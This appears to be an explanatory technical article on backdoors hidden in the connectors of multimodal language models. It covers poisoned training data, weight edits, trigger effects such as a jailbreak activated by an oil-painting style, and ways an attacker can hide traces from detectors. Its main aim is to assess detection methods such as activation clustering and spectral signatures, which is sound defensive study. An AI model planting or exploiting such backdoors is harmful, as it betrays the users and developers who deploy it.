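# Finding and removing backdoors in multimodal large language models: latent clustering, activation analysis and the audit of poisoned connectors

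## What is a connector, and how can it carry a hidden trigger?

A multimodal large language model (MLLM) is a language model that also takes images, audio or other non-text input. Developers often build one by connecting a ready-made encoder, which turns images or sounds into lists of numbers, to a ready-made language model through a small network called the connector or projector. The connector is often the only part they train from scratch. A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has hidden in a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. Connectors take little compute to train and are easy to share, and the language model receives all its information about an image through them. A poisoned connector can therefore bring a backdoor into a system whose other parts are clean.

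### One image, from pixels to answer

*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA-1.5, an open model with a simple design. Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a dog on a lawn and asks what animal it shows. The software first resizes the photograph to 336 by 336 pixels, then passes it to the encoder. The encoder is a version of CLIP, a network that learned from images and their captions. *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024) gives its full name as ViT-L/14, where 14 is the width in pixels of the square patches into which it cuts the image. There are 24 rows of 24 patches, 576 in all, and the encoder computes a vector of 1,024 numbers for each patch.

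The language model, Vicuna-7B, cannot use these vectors as they stand. It works on tokens (words or pieces of words), and it represents each token as a vector of 4,096 numbers. The connector closes this gap: it takes each patch's 1,024 numbers and computes 4,096 new ones. The 576 resulting vectors enter the language model together with the vectors for the user's question, and the model writes its answer one token at a time. In symbols,

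answer = L(C(E(x)), q),

where x is the image, q the question, E the encoder, C the connector and L the language model. A vector that a model computes for an input at some internal stage is a latent representation. C(E(x)) is the post-connector representation, and many defences start there, because any effect that the image has on the answer must pass through it.

LLaVA-1.5's connector is a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with two layers, one of the simplest kinds of neural network. The first layer has 1,024 × 4,096 weights (the numbers that a network learns in training) and the second has 4,096 × 4,096. With a few thousand additive constants, the connector has 20,979,712 parameters, roughly 0.3% of the language model's 7 billion or so. Training so small a network takes little compute. Liu and colleagues first trained the connector on 558,000 image–text pairs, which took about six hours on eight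 A100 graphics processors. They then tuned the system on 665,000 examples of instructions and answers, which took about twenty more hours.

### Connector designs

The MLP projector is one of three common designs. Some models simplify it. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), Gemma 3 cuts a larger image into 4,096 patches, averages neighbouring patches until 256 vectors remain, and passes these through a single linear layer.

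A query-based connector also compresses the image, but it learns what to keep. The standard example is the Q-Former, which *BLIP-2* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) places between a frozen encoder and a frozen language model, meaning that training leaves the weights of both unchanged. The Q-Former holds 32 learned vectors, called queries. They collect information from the encoder's output through attention, an operation that determines how much one vector draws on others. For one of the encoders in the study, the Q-Former turns 257 vectors of 1,024 numbers into 32 vectors of 768. A linear layer then fits these to the language model. The Q-Former has 188 million parameters, about nine times as many as LLaVA-1.5's projector.

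Cross-attention connectors add layers inside the language model itself. *Flamingo* (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, 2022) reduces each image to 64 visual tokens and inserts new layers between the frozen layers of the language model, so that the text can draw on the image at many depths. The output of each new layer is multiplied by a learned factor that starts at zero, so the combined model behaves exactly like the original language model at the start of training. These additions are large, with between 1.4 and 10.2 billion trainable parameters by Li and colleagues' count, depending on the size of the model. They are also hard to detach and share as a separate file. For that reason, *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a laboratory study of poisoned connectors, leaves this design out of its scenario.

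### The vocabulary of backdoors

*ProjLens* (2026), a study of backdoors in LLaVA-1.5, contains a harmless example. The researchers fine-tuned the model (trained it further on data for a particular task) to caption photographs. In some training samples, they put a patch of colour at a fixed place in the photograph and added the phrase "Bad model with backdoor injection" to the end of the caption. The fine-tuned model captions ordinary photographs normally but adds the phrase when a photograph has the patch.

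The patch is the trigger, and the altered samples form the poisoned pool. The poisoning rate is the poisoned samples' share of the training set. Not every study calculates it this way, so comparisons need care. *ProjLens* gives a rate of 10% but divides by the number of clean samples only. With 100 poisoned samples and 1,000 clean ones, for example, the poisoned share of the whole set is 9.1%. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's output. Here it was 98.3%, compared with zero before poisoning.

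The researchers changed only the connector. The model's scores on two general benchmarks fell by at most one percentage point, so a buyer who ran only the usual tests would have had little reason to suspect tampering.

Research on ordinary connectors helps explain how such a small part can have this effect. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, studied a projector in front of a far larger language model. They found that a simple classifier could tell an object from its background using only the projector's output, and that all 78 layers of the language model added very little to that. They also note that a connector's output acts on a frozen language model like an instruction in the prompt, and a stronger prompt can override it. They were discussing intended behaviour, but a stronger prompt should also override planted behaviour, at least sometimes.

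### Poisoned data and poisoned components

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a connector through the training data. Companies that tune MLLMs need many samples, and they often crawl the web for them or pay outside firms to label them. If an attacker slips poisoned samples into that supply, the company implants the backdoor itself through ordinary training. The defender is then in a fairly good position, because the company still has the poisoned samples.

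The attacker can also supply the finished connector. Wang and colleagues describe a developer who downloads a clean encoder and a clean language model from their official sources, then adds a connector from a third party. The defender has the connector's weights but no training data. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) draw the same distinction for coding agents, between poisoned datasets and poisoned model checkpoints (saved files of weights).

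Lee and colleagues note that most current vision-language models have no separate connector to swap, because the encoder and the language model were trained together. Some developers do release connectors separately. Wang and colleagues point to PandaGPT and NExT-GPT, whose connectors were released as separate files, and to LLaVA's projector-only weights. Lee and colleagues trained a projector of about 50 million parameters so that GLM-5.2, a text-only model with 743 billion, could process images. Their company, Baseten, offers the result for download as *GLM-5.2-Vision (FP8)*, and according to the model card, neither the encoder's developers nor the language model's took part. *GLM-5.2-TR3-Vision*, a community model, combines Baseten's projector with compressed language-model weights from other suppliers. In *GLM-Local-Vision Checkpoint (Mixed Dataset Step 1000)*, another developer shared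 a different projector they had trained for the same language model.

A component can contain a backdoor even if no training data was poisoned, and searching for poisoned samples will not reveal a backdoor of this kind. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) describes a backdoor made by editing fewer than ten rarely active neurons, with no retraining. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Plant Hidden Backdoors in Vision Models by Editing Weights Directly*, reports similar laboratory results for models that process images.

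### What a defender can examine

Defenders therefore work in four different situations, depending on what they hold:

1. **Training data.** The defender has the samples and wants to know which of them are poisoned.
2. **Incoming inputs.** The model is already in service, and the defender must decide, one input at a time, whether a trigger is present.
3. **Weights with a clean reference.** The defender has the suspect component and a trusted copy or version of it, and can subtract one set of weights from the other.
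4. **Weights without a clean reference.** The defender has only the suspect component or the assembled model.

There is some dispute about which of these to plan for. Writing about text models, Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue in *can we find whether models have been backdoored* that a defender should not count on having the training data, since an attacker may delete the poisoned samples and an outside auditor never had them. The argument is convincing for a downloaded connector, but much less so for a company that tunes its own connector on purchased data, because the attacker cannot access the company's copy of the data.

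Dimitris Papailiopoulos of Microsoft told Help Net Security that reliable detection requires a comparison with the original, unmodified weights, but a newly trained connector may have no such original.

Without one, the defender has to judge behaviour or weights in isolation. Hughes and colleagues raise a more basic difficulty, which is that any language model contains countless conditional behaviours that look like backdoors. For example, a model answers in Spanish when a prompt begins with "Respond Spanish:", and the mechanism is much like a trigger's. A search for arbitrary backdoors will therefore raise many false alarms. Hughes and colleagues conclude that the defender must know what the attacker wants the model to do, but someone who has just downloaded a file is unlikely to know that.

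### How to score a detector

A detector's value depends on both its true positive rate (TPR), which is the share of poisoned items it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR), which is the share of clean items it flags by mistake. A claim of detection without both rates is hard to assess. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood, the chief information security officer of the security company Exabeam, objects that Microsoft's advice to let AI agents audit model weights came with no detection rates, false positive rates or costs.

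Most detectors compute a score and raise an alarm above some threshold, so changing the threshold moves the TPR and FPR together. The scanner in Tanveer's *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) examined 22 language models, five of them backdoored. It labelled four of the five "backdoored", and the fifth and all 17 clean models "suspicious". If only "backdoored" counts as an alarm, the TPR is 80% and the FPR is zero. If "suspicious" counts as well, both rates are 100% and the scanner can't distinguish backdoored models from clean ones. The sample is also so small that, even with no false alarms among the 17 clean models, the usual 95% confidence interval allows a true FPR of almost 20%.

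Researchers use the AUROC to compare detectors without choosing a threshold. It is the area under the curve that plots TPR against FPR as the threshold varies, and it equals the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned item scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Tanveer's labels give an AUROC of 0.90, but the scanner cannot catch the fifth backdoored model without flagging every clean one.

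Whether an FPR is tolerable depends on how rare the poisoned items are. Take a service that receives a million images, of which 100 carry a trigger, and a detector with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5%. It catches 95 of the triggered images. It also flags 5% of the 999,900 clean ones, which is 49,995 false alarms. Only one alarm in about 527 is genuine. In general, the share of alarms that are genuine is

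TPR × p / (TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)),

where p is the share of poisoned items. For half of the alarms to be genuine in this example, the FPR would have to fall to about 0.01%, or one clean image in ten thousand.

The same detector does much better on a training set of 10,000 samples with 1,000 poisoned ones. It flags 950 of these and 450 clean samples, so about two alarms in three are genuine. False alarms also do less harm in training data, where each one removes a single clean sample. On a live service, each one means turning away a legitimate user or paying someone to look at the image. Liu and colleagues found that they could discard up to 75% of LLaVA's training mixture at random without a significant loss of performance. An FPR of 5% on their 665,000 tuning samples would remove about 33,000. The 50 or so poisoned samples that the detector misses in the smaller example matter more because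 they stay in the training set.

### Evidence from real use

As of December 2026, the known examples of poisoned connectors all come from laboratories. Microsoft, likewise, has not seen attackers use its weight-editing technique.

Attackers do spread malware through sites where people download models. In May 2026, a repository impersonating an OpenAI release reached the top of the trending list on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reports about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, though the attackers may have inflated that figure. When victims started a script, it ran an ordinary program that stole passwords and other data. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the site and found five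 malicious ones. These also used conventional malware, along with altered chat templates, the text that software wraps around each prompt.

That scan does not show that connectors are free of backdoors. According to *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026), a Russian news report, the tool that Düzgün released alongside it inspects model files and chat templates without running the model, and such a check would not reveal a backdoor in the weights. Victims might not notice one either, since the model behaves normally until someone presents the trigger. Few people may have been exposed so far, though. Baseten's model card for its GLM-5.2 build listed 24 downloads in the preceding month.

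## What happens inside a poisoned connector?

Two studies from 2026 describe different changes inside poisoned connectors. *ProjLens* reports that tuning on poisoned data shifts every image's representation in one shared direction, whether or not the image has a trigger. In *Cross-Modal Backdoors in Multimodal Large Language Models*, another version of their study of third-party connectors, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) instead describe a small region of latent space that ordinary inputs do not reach. A defender who has never seen the trigger might detect the shared shift using clean inputs, but could not find the isolated region that way.

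### Four backdoors in one projector

ProjLens tuned only LLaVA-1.5's projector, with one poisoned sample for every ten clean ones. Besides the colour patch that adds a phrase to a caption, it planted three backdoors. Noise spread over the whole image makes the model refuse to answer questions. A small icon makes it describe a pink elephant flying in the sky, whatever the photograph shows. An image in an oil-painting style makes it comply with harmful requests.

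| Backdoor | Trigger | ASR | Target's probability on clean images, before → after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Noise over the whole image | 91.8% | 13.3% → 50.9% |
| Added phrase | Colour patch | 98.3% | 0.6% → 4.7% |
| False caption | Icon | 97.0% | 4.6% → 9.1% |
| Jailbreak | Oil-painting style | 82.0% | 17.4% → 72.4% |

The projectors also learned their intended tasks. With the refusal backdoor, for example, accuracy on clean questions rose from 57.9% to 66.7%. General ability fell with the jailbreak, however, although *ProjLens* concludes that it survives the poisoning. The jailbroken model's score fell from 80.2% to 62.5% on POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that are not in the picture, and from 24.3% to 17.7% on MathVista, which tests mathematical reasoning about images. Either drop would have given a buyer reason to investigate the model.

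The last column of the table shows the average probability that the model assigned to each token of the attacker's target output, given the tokens before it, which the ASR doesn't capture. The average is a geometric mean. For refusals, it rose from 13.3% to 50.9% on clean images, even though the model still answered clean questions normally. This is possible because the average is per token. At 50.9% per token, a complete 25-token refusal would have a probability of about one in 20 million.

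It is harder to tell how much of the rise comes from the backdoor, because *ProjLens* compares the poisoned projector only with the projector before tuning, and any tuning changes what a model tends to write. A projector tuned on the clean samples alone would be a better comparison. For the added phrase, the target output seems to include an ordinary caption, so better captioning could account for some of the increase. This explanation is much weaker for the jailbreak. The clean samples taught the model to refuse harmful requests, and its rate of harmless answers on clean images rose from 25.0% to 99.2%, but the probability of the compliant answer still rose.

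### Trigger information in the connector's output

These backdoors can work only if the trigger changes the post-connector representation. To look for that change, the researchers trained a small classifier, the Visual Trigger Probe, to distinguish images with the trigger from the same images without it. The probe takes as input the average of an image's 576 post-connector vectors.

They scored the probe by F1, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are genuine) with recall (the TPR). Its F1 was 98.2% for the oil-painting style, 85.7% for the noise, 82.1% for the colour patch and 71.0% for the icon. The researchers also tried two triggers that failed to produce a working backdoor. For a smaller patch, the ASR was 1.5% and the probe's F1 was 19.4%. For noise confined to a small area, the figures were 7.7% and 56.1%.

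*ProjLens* infers that a backdoor works only when the projector makes the trigger separable from ordinary image content. The two failures fit that claim, but among the four successes, ASR did not rise with F1. The icon had the lowest F1 and an ASR of 97.0%, while the oil-painting style had the highest F1 and the lowest ASR. Averaging may partly explain this. A small icon alters only some of the 576 vectors, so it nearly disappears in the average, but the language model receives the vectors individually.

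The F1 scores also make the probe look better than it is. The researchers built its data from pairs, one clean image and one triggered copy, so a classifier that flagged every image would have a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 66.7%. The icon's 71.0% is barely above that. Assuming equal numbers of clean and triggered images in the test set, the published precision and recall imply these false positive rates:

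| Trigger | TPR | Implied FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Oil-painting style | 98% | 2% |
| Noise over the whole image | 89% | 19% |
| Colour patch | 83% | 19% |
| Icon | 72% | 31% |
| Smaller patch (failed backdoor) | 11% | 7% |
| Local noise (failed backdoor) | 70% | 79% |

Even a false positive rate of 2% would produce far too many false alarms on a service where triggers are rare. The researchers also trained the probe on examples of the trigger it was meant to find, which a defender would rarely have. The published scores are for tuned projectors, so they do not measure how much of the separation the poisoning created. An encoder such as CLIP can presumably tell an oil painting from a photograph without poisoning.

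### The search for trigger neurons

For the refusal backdoor, the researchers found no group of neurons inside LLaVA's projector that stayed quiet on clean images and became active on triggered ones. If the trigger is visible in the projector's output, a few such neurons might have existed, and a defender could have found and deleted them. The researchers measured the average activation of each of the 4,096 neurons between the projector's two layers, and how often each was active, on clean images and on triggered ones. The two sets of measurements had almost identical distributions.

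*ProjLens* concludes that the projector has no dedicated trigger neurons. The evidence rules out a large group of them, but a curve covering 4,096 neurons would hardly change if only five behaved differently. The result also concerns backdoors created by training on poisoned data, whereas an attacker who edits weights by hand can confine a backdoor to a few neurons, as Microsoft's researchers did.

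Backdoors in text-only models can also rely on components that the model uses normally. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) studied models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters in which a trigger switches the language of the answer. Attention heads (units that move information between tokens) in the early layers detect the trigger. These heads overlap substantially with the ones that handle the output language in normal use.

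LLaVA's projector has no attention heads and processes each patch separately, so its mechanism must differ in detail. But the language model in *ProjLens* was frozen, so it could already write a refusal before anyone poisoned the projector, which only had to steer it towards one. In either case, the defender has no obvious extra part to look for.

### Taking the weight difference apart

A defender who has the projector from before the tuning can subtract its weights from the tuned projector's weights to get the weight difference, ΔW. For the second layer alone, ΔW has almost 17 million entries, too many to interpret one at a time.

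Singular value decomposition (SVD) rewrites such a table of numbers as a sum of simple parts, from the largest to the smallest. Each part measures how well an input matches one pattern and adds a matching amount of one direction to the output. In symbols,

ΔW x = σ₁(v₁·x)u₁ + σ₂(v₂·x)u₂ + …

Here x is the input, v₁ is the first pattern, v₁·x measures how well x matches it, and u₁ is the direction that the first part adds. The singular value σ₁ is the part's strength. The sum of the first k parts, called the rank-k approximation, is the closest approximation of ΔW that k parts can give. If the projector had learned only one simple rule during tuning, the first part would account for nearly all of ΔW.

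*ProjLens* found that the first component of ΔW, the change in the projector's weights, accounted for less than half of the total variation for the jailbreak and about 20% for the other backdoors. The paper calls this diffuse. It is diffuse compared with a change confined to one component, but 20% is still a large share for one of 4,096 components, which would each have about 0.02% if all were equal. *ProjLens* does not report the same figure for a projector tuned on clean data, which would show whether 20% is unusual.

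The leading parts do not dominate the weight difference, but they may still contain the backdoor. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) found that in fine-tuned language models the leading parts correspond to newly learned behaviours. To test this in the projector, ProjLens subtracted the first k parts from the tuned weights, one layer at a time, and measured how well the model did its normal task. The scores in the table must be for triggered images, because the refusal model answered 66.7% of clean questions correctly, so a rise means the backdoor has weakened. Captions are scored by CIDEr, which measures how closely they match those written by people.

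| Backdoor (score) | Layer | Nothing removed | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 | Clean images, nothing removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal (accuracy) | 1 | 6.0% | 20.8% | 70.5% | 62.3% | 60.7% | 61.8% | 66.7% |
| Refusal (accuracy) | 2 | 6.0% | 65.6% | 70.5% | 61.8% | 61.2% | 61.8% | 66.7% |
| Added phrase (CIDEr) | 1 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.92 |
| Added phrase (CIDEr) | 2 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.92 |
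| False caption (CIDEr) | 1 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| False caption (CIDEr) | 2 | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.95 |
| Jailbreak (harmless answers) | 1 | 28.9% | 86.9% | 81.1% | 78.9% | 77.9% | 76.0% | 99.2% |
| Jailbreak (harmless answers) | 2 | 29.9% | 37.9% | 52.2% | 53.3% | 51.6% | 52.2% | 99.2% |

For the refusal backdoor, removing two parts from either layer fully restores the model's accuracy. For the jailbreak, removing one part from the first layer achieves most of the improvement, and removing more makes the result slightly worse.

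The results differ for the two captioning backdoors. The false-caption model recovers to 0.42 at best, less than half its score on clean images. In the added-phrase model, removing parts of the second layer lowers the score. The table gives no ASR after removal, so it is unclear whether these backdoors survived or whether removal also erased what the projector had learned about captioning. A loss of learned captioning is plausible for the added-phrase model, since the model scored only 0.24 on clean images from that dataset before any tuning. It does not explain the false-caption model's low score, since the untuned model scored 0.80 on the false-caption dataset.

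*ProjLens* also ran the test in reverse for the refusal backdoor, adding the leading parts of ΔW to the clean projector. Adding one part had no effect. Adding three parts in each layer gave an ASR of 75.4%, and the best reconstruction reached 89.1%, close to the original 91.8%. This is good evidence that a few parts of ΔW are enough to carry the refusal backdoor. The paper extends this conclusion to multimodal backdoors in general, but the captioning results do not support this.

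### A shift that every image shares

To see what the new weights do to an image, the researchers passed each image through the projector from before the tuning and through the tuned one, then subtracted the first output from the second. This gives 576 difference vectors, one for each patch. They applied SVD again, and this time the first component stood out. It consists of a direction in the language model's 4,096-dimensional space and 576 numbers for how far each patch's vector moves in that direction.

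The direction was nearly the same for every image. The researchers measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. For three of the backdoors, the directions for different images had an average similarity above 0.99, even when one image was clean and the other triggered. For refusals, the average was 0.92 between clean and triggered images. The amounts varied much more, with similarities between 0.33 and 0.46.

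For the refusal backdoor, the researchers also used the logit lens to see which words the direction resembled. This method compares a vector inside the model with the vectors for the words in its vocabulary. The top matches included "I" and "m", the start of "I'm sorry", and "given", which appears later in the target sentence. "Nor", which is not in that sentence, was just as common a match as "given". *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) notes that logit-lens readings are unreliable in a model's early layers, and a connector's output enters the language model before the first layer. The matches are suggestive, but weaker evidence than the removal test.

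The vectors of patches with larger feature norms moved further, with a correlation above 0.95. A patch's feature norm is the length of the vector that the encoder produced for it. *ProjLens* bases its account of activation on this result. Tuning makes the projector push every image towards the attacker's output, with a strength that depends on the feature norms. A trigger changes the norms of some patches and so changes how far they move, which is enough to change the answer. Clean images keep the same answer, but the target becomes more probable, which would explain the rise from 13.3% to 50.9%.

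The measurements are consistent with this account but do not establish it. A network like this projector roughly scales its output with its input, so nearly any change to its weights will move a long vector further than a short one. We should therefore expect a high correlation with the norm after harmless tuning too. The correlation also compares patches within an image, so it does not show that triggers raise the norms enough to change a normal answer into the attacker's. *ProjLens* does not report a direct test, which would be to add the shared direction to a clean image's representation and see whether the model gives the attacker's output.

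A shared direction could also come from ordinary tuning. Petrowitsch and colleagues cite earlier work in which narrow fine-tuning shifted a language model's activations even on unrelated text. In their own experiments with text-only models, they trained a control for each backdoor on the same prompts with normal answers. One backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests, and comparing that model with the original put refusal words at the top of several lists. In one version of the experiment, refusal words were just as prominent for the control. They reflected training's effect on refusals in both models and were not evidence of a trigger. "I" and "m" could likewise reflect the effects of training without indicating a trigger.

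### A small region that other modalities can reach

In Wang and colleagues' study, the attacker uses the finished system like any other customer after a developer has installed the poisoned connector. The attacker sends a prepared input with a matching prompt, and needs neither access to the full model nor repeated attempts. An ordinary image backdoor would be useless on a service that accepts only audio, so the researchers asked whether a backdoor planted with one kind of input could be activated with another.

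The poisoned pool consisted of one seed sample, such as a photograph, and 49 variants of it. After tuning, the post-connector representations of these 50 samples lie close together, and the language model responds to representations in that region with a fixed sentence, "This is a backdoor". The attacker alters each input so that its representation lands in the region. The region serves as the trigger, so there is no patch or icon to look for.

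Clean inputs stay well away from this region. In PandaGPT, a model whose encoder places images, sound and text in a common space, the researchers planted the backdoor through each of these three modalities separately. They then measured the cosine similarity between the region's centre and 500 clean inputs of each kind. The average ranged from 0.19 (79 degrees from the centre), for images when the backdoor had been planted with audio, to 0.54 (57 degrees), for images when it had been planted with an image. After the attacker altered the inputs, the averages rose to between 0.95 and nearly 1, and the distance to the centre fell by 87% on average.

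The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for altered inputs, counting an attack as successful only if the answer contains the complete target sentence. NExT-GPT has a similar connector, but its developers tuned the language model differently.

| Model | Backdoor planted with | Image inputs | Audio inputs | Text inputs (embeddings only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PandaGPT | Image | 99.5% | 99.2% | 99.4% |
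| PandaGPT | Audio | 74.5% | 99.8% | 98.5% |
| PandaGPT | Text | 92.5% | 95.0% | 99.7% |
| NExT-GPT | Image | 99.7% | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| NExT-GPT | Audio | 96.0% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| NExT-GPT | Text | 99.0% | 99.8% | 99.9% |

For the text column, Wang and colleagues altered the embeddings, the numbers that the encoder computes from the text, rather than the words themselves. A customer who can only type has no way to do that. Wang and colleagues describe the text results as a diagnostic of the latent space rather than a practical attack. They also altered audio after its conversion to features, so the audio figures do not show that a sound file played to the system would work.

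These are also the best results for each combination, usually with the largest alterations that the researchers allowed. With the smallest alterations, images activated PandaGPT's audio-planted backdoor 1.5% of the time instead of 74.5%. That combination also started with the greatest distance between clean inputs and the region. The region's isolation therefore makes a practical difference, at least when the attacker can make only small changes to an input.

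Some altered inputs can force a chosen answer from a clean model too, so the poisoned connector doesn't account for all of these successes. When the researchers altered inputs to a PandaGPT system with a clean connector, they obtained the target sentence from 81.5% of images, 98.5% of audio inputs and 99.2% of text embeddings. With the image-planted backdoor, the figures were 99.5%, 99.2% and 99.4%. The backdoor thus adds 18 percentage points for images and less than one point for the other two. It mainly changes the access that the attacker needs. The attacker had to adjust each input using feedback from the full model when the connector was clean, but needed to know only the encoder, the connector and the region's centre when it was poisoned.

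With all three ways of planting the backdoor, the model never produced the target sentence on clean inputs, so the leakage rate was zero. The image-planted backdoor changed each of the three captioning scores on clean inputs by no more than 0.001. The poisoned weights stayed close to the clean ones, with cosine similarities above 0.97. Further tuning on clean data mostly failed to remove the backdoor.

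A region of this kind can exist even when the connector is clean. In *Under the Skin*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used versions of LLaVA, InternVL, Qwen-VL and Gemma with a backdoor that responds to a trigger word in the text. They activated the backdoor with altered images, without changing the model or including the word in the prompt. The language model receives image vectors and word vectors in the same form, so an image vector close enough to the trigger word's vector can have the same effect. The attacker in this study needs the model's weights and must already know the trigger word. Still, a defender who finds that an image sets off a backdoor can't assume that the connector is at fault.

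### What each picture leaves for a detector

Much of the difference between the two sets of findings is probably due to the attackers' different powers. In *ProjLens*, the attacker supplies data and the victim trains the projector normally, so nothing prevents the backdoor from affecting clean images. In Wang and colleagues' scenario, the attacker does the training and can keep the connector's behaviour on clean inputs close to the original. The studies also measured different things. *ProjLens* measured how far each image moved during tuning, while Wang and colleagues measured where inputs ended up relative to the region. A connector could have both a shared shift and an isolated region.

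A defender who has the earlier projector can look for a shared shift by running a few hundred ordinary photographs through both versions, subtracting the outputs and examining the common direction. To tell a backdoor from harmless tuning, they would also need to compare the shift with the one in a cleanly tuned projector.

Without the earlier projector, the defender can still measure the probability of a suspicious output on clean images if they can guess that output. Refusals and compliant answers to harmful requests are easy to guess, and their probabilities rose the most in *ProjLens*. The probability of the pink elephant output, which a defender is unlikely to test for, rose by less than five percentage points.

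An attacker can also remove the traces a backdoor leaves on clean inputs. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained versions of their text-only backdoors to behave more like the original model when no trigger was present. One of these backdoors makes the model bring up whales when triggered. A detection method that compares the backdoored and original models' output probabilities on ordinary text first ranked a whale-related word as the most suspicious token. After the extra training, the highest-ranked whale-related word was 8,582nd out of about 72,500, although the backdoor still worked. The experiment has no direct counterpart for connectors, but Wang and colleagues' zero leakage suggests that connector backdoors can leave just as little trace on clean inputs.

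If the region is isolated, running clean inputs through the connector is unlikely to help find it. A defender who has only the connector must search a space of thousands of dimensions for a small region without knowing where its centre is. Having the poisoned pool makes the search easier because the 50 samples lie close together, though some of that closeness is ordinary, since 50 variants of any photograph would resemble one another.

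Defenders may do better by comparing incoming inputs with one another. The attacker has to bring every altered input close to the same centre, so the altered inputs must also be close to each other. Two inputs that each have a cosine similarity of 0.95 to the centre have a similarity of at least 0.8 to each other. Even a defender who knew nothing about the region would have reason for suspicion if a photograph of a street and a recording of rain had nearly the same post-connector representation. Wang and colleagues did not test such a check. It would need at least two altered inputs, and an attacker who expected it could aim for different parts of the region.

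## How does clustering latent representations reveal poisoned samples?

If all poisoned samples contain the same trigger, their latent representations should also have something in common, and a defender who has the training data can look for a distinct group among them. Researchers first tried this on classifiers, networks that give each input one label from a fixed list. An attacker who wants a classifier to classify stop signs as speed-limit signs can photograph stop signs with a sticky note on them, label the photographs "speed limit" and add them to the training data. The speed-limit class then contains both real speed-limit signs and stop signs with sticky notes, and two methods from 2018 try to separate them.

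### Activation Clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, start from the reasons behind a label. A poisoned network gives the same label to a real speed-limit sign and to a stop sign with a note on it, but it responds to different features in each. That difference should be visible in the network's activations. Their method has five steps:

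1. Train the network on the suspect data, poison included.
2. Run every training sample through it and record the activations of the last hidden layer, just before the output.
3. Sort these activation vectors by label and treat each class separately.
4. Reduce each vector to ten numbers with independent component analysis, which looks for directions that vary independently of one another. Distances become less informative in spaces with very many dimensions.
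5. Split the class in two with k-means. This algorithm places two centres, assigns each sample to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its samples, and repeats.

K-means returns two groups even when the class is clean, so the defender still has to decide whether one of them is poisoned. The cheapest test compares their sizes. Clean classes tended to split roughly in half, while classes with 15% poison split 85 to 15. The silhouette score measures how well two groups fit the data. If a is a sample's average distance to the rest of its own group, and b its average distance to the other group, the sample's score is

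(b − a) / max(a, b).

The average silhouette score over all samples is close to 1 when the two groups are compact and far apart, and close to 0 when a single cluster has been split arbitrarily. Exclusionary reclassification, the test that requires the most computation, trains a new network without the suspect group and then uses it to label that group. If the new network classifies most of the samples labeled as speed limits as stop signs, the group is poisoned.

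When 10% of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, was poisoned, clustering the latent representations put 99.97% of samples in the correct group. It made no mistakes on traffic signs or on film reviews, where the trigger was a signature at the end of the text. Merging the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one varied class hardly changed the MNIST result. Clustering the raw pixels of the digits was only 58.6% accurate, so the separation depends on what the network has learned.

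Deciding which groups were poisoned was harder. Chen and colleagues list silhouette scores for ten classes, each in a poisoned and a clean version, and suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15. At 0.15, the test flags seven of the ten poisoned classes and none of the clean ones, while at 0.10 it flags nine poisoned classes and three clean ones. The size test has a similar weakness, since a traffic-sign class with 30% poison split 71 to 29 and two clean digit classes split 70 to 30. Chen and colleagues recommend exclusionary reclassification, the only test that judged every class correctly. It requires a new training run for each suspect group, which takes little compute for a digit classifier but a lot for an MLLM.

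### Spectral Signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for a single direction instead of two groups. They too train on the suspect data and treat each class separately. They subtract the class average r̄ from each sample's representation r, then use SVD to find v, the direction along which the class varies most. Each sample gets the score

((r − r̄)·v)².

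The defender supplies an upper limit on the number of poisoned samples, removes 1.5 times that many samples from the top of the ranking, and trains a new network on the rest.

The squaring matters because v and −v are equally valid results of the SVD, so the poisoned samples can lie at either end. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) applies the method to federated learning, in which many parties train one model without pooling their data. It omits the square and flags only samples well above the average, so it would miss the poisoned samples whenever the SVD returned the direction pointing away from them.

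Poisoned samples attract v because they add variance. If they make up a share ε of the class, and the centres of the two populations are a distance d apart, the gap adds ε(1 − ε)d² to the variance along the line between the centres. Tran and colleagues prove that v separates the populations, with a share of less than ε of each on the wrong side, whenever

d² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

where σ² is the most that either population varies in any direction. With 250 poisoned samples among 5,000 clean ones, ε is 4.8% and the centres must be about 11σ apart. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and a smaller gap may do in practice.

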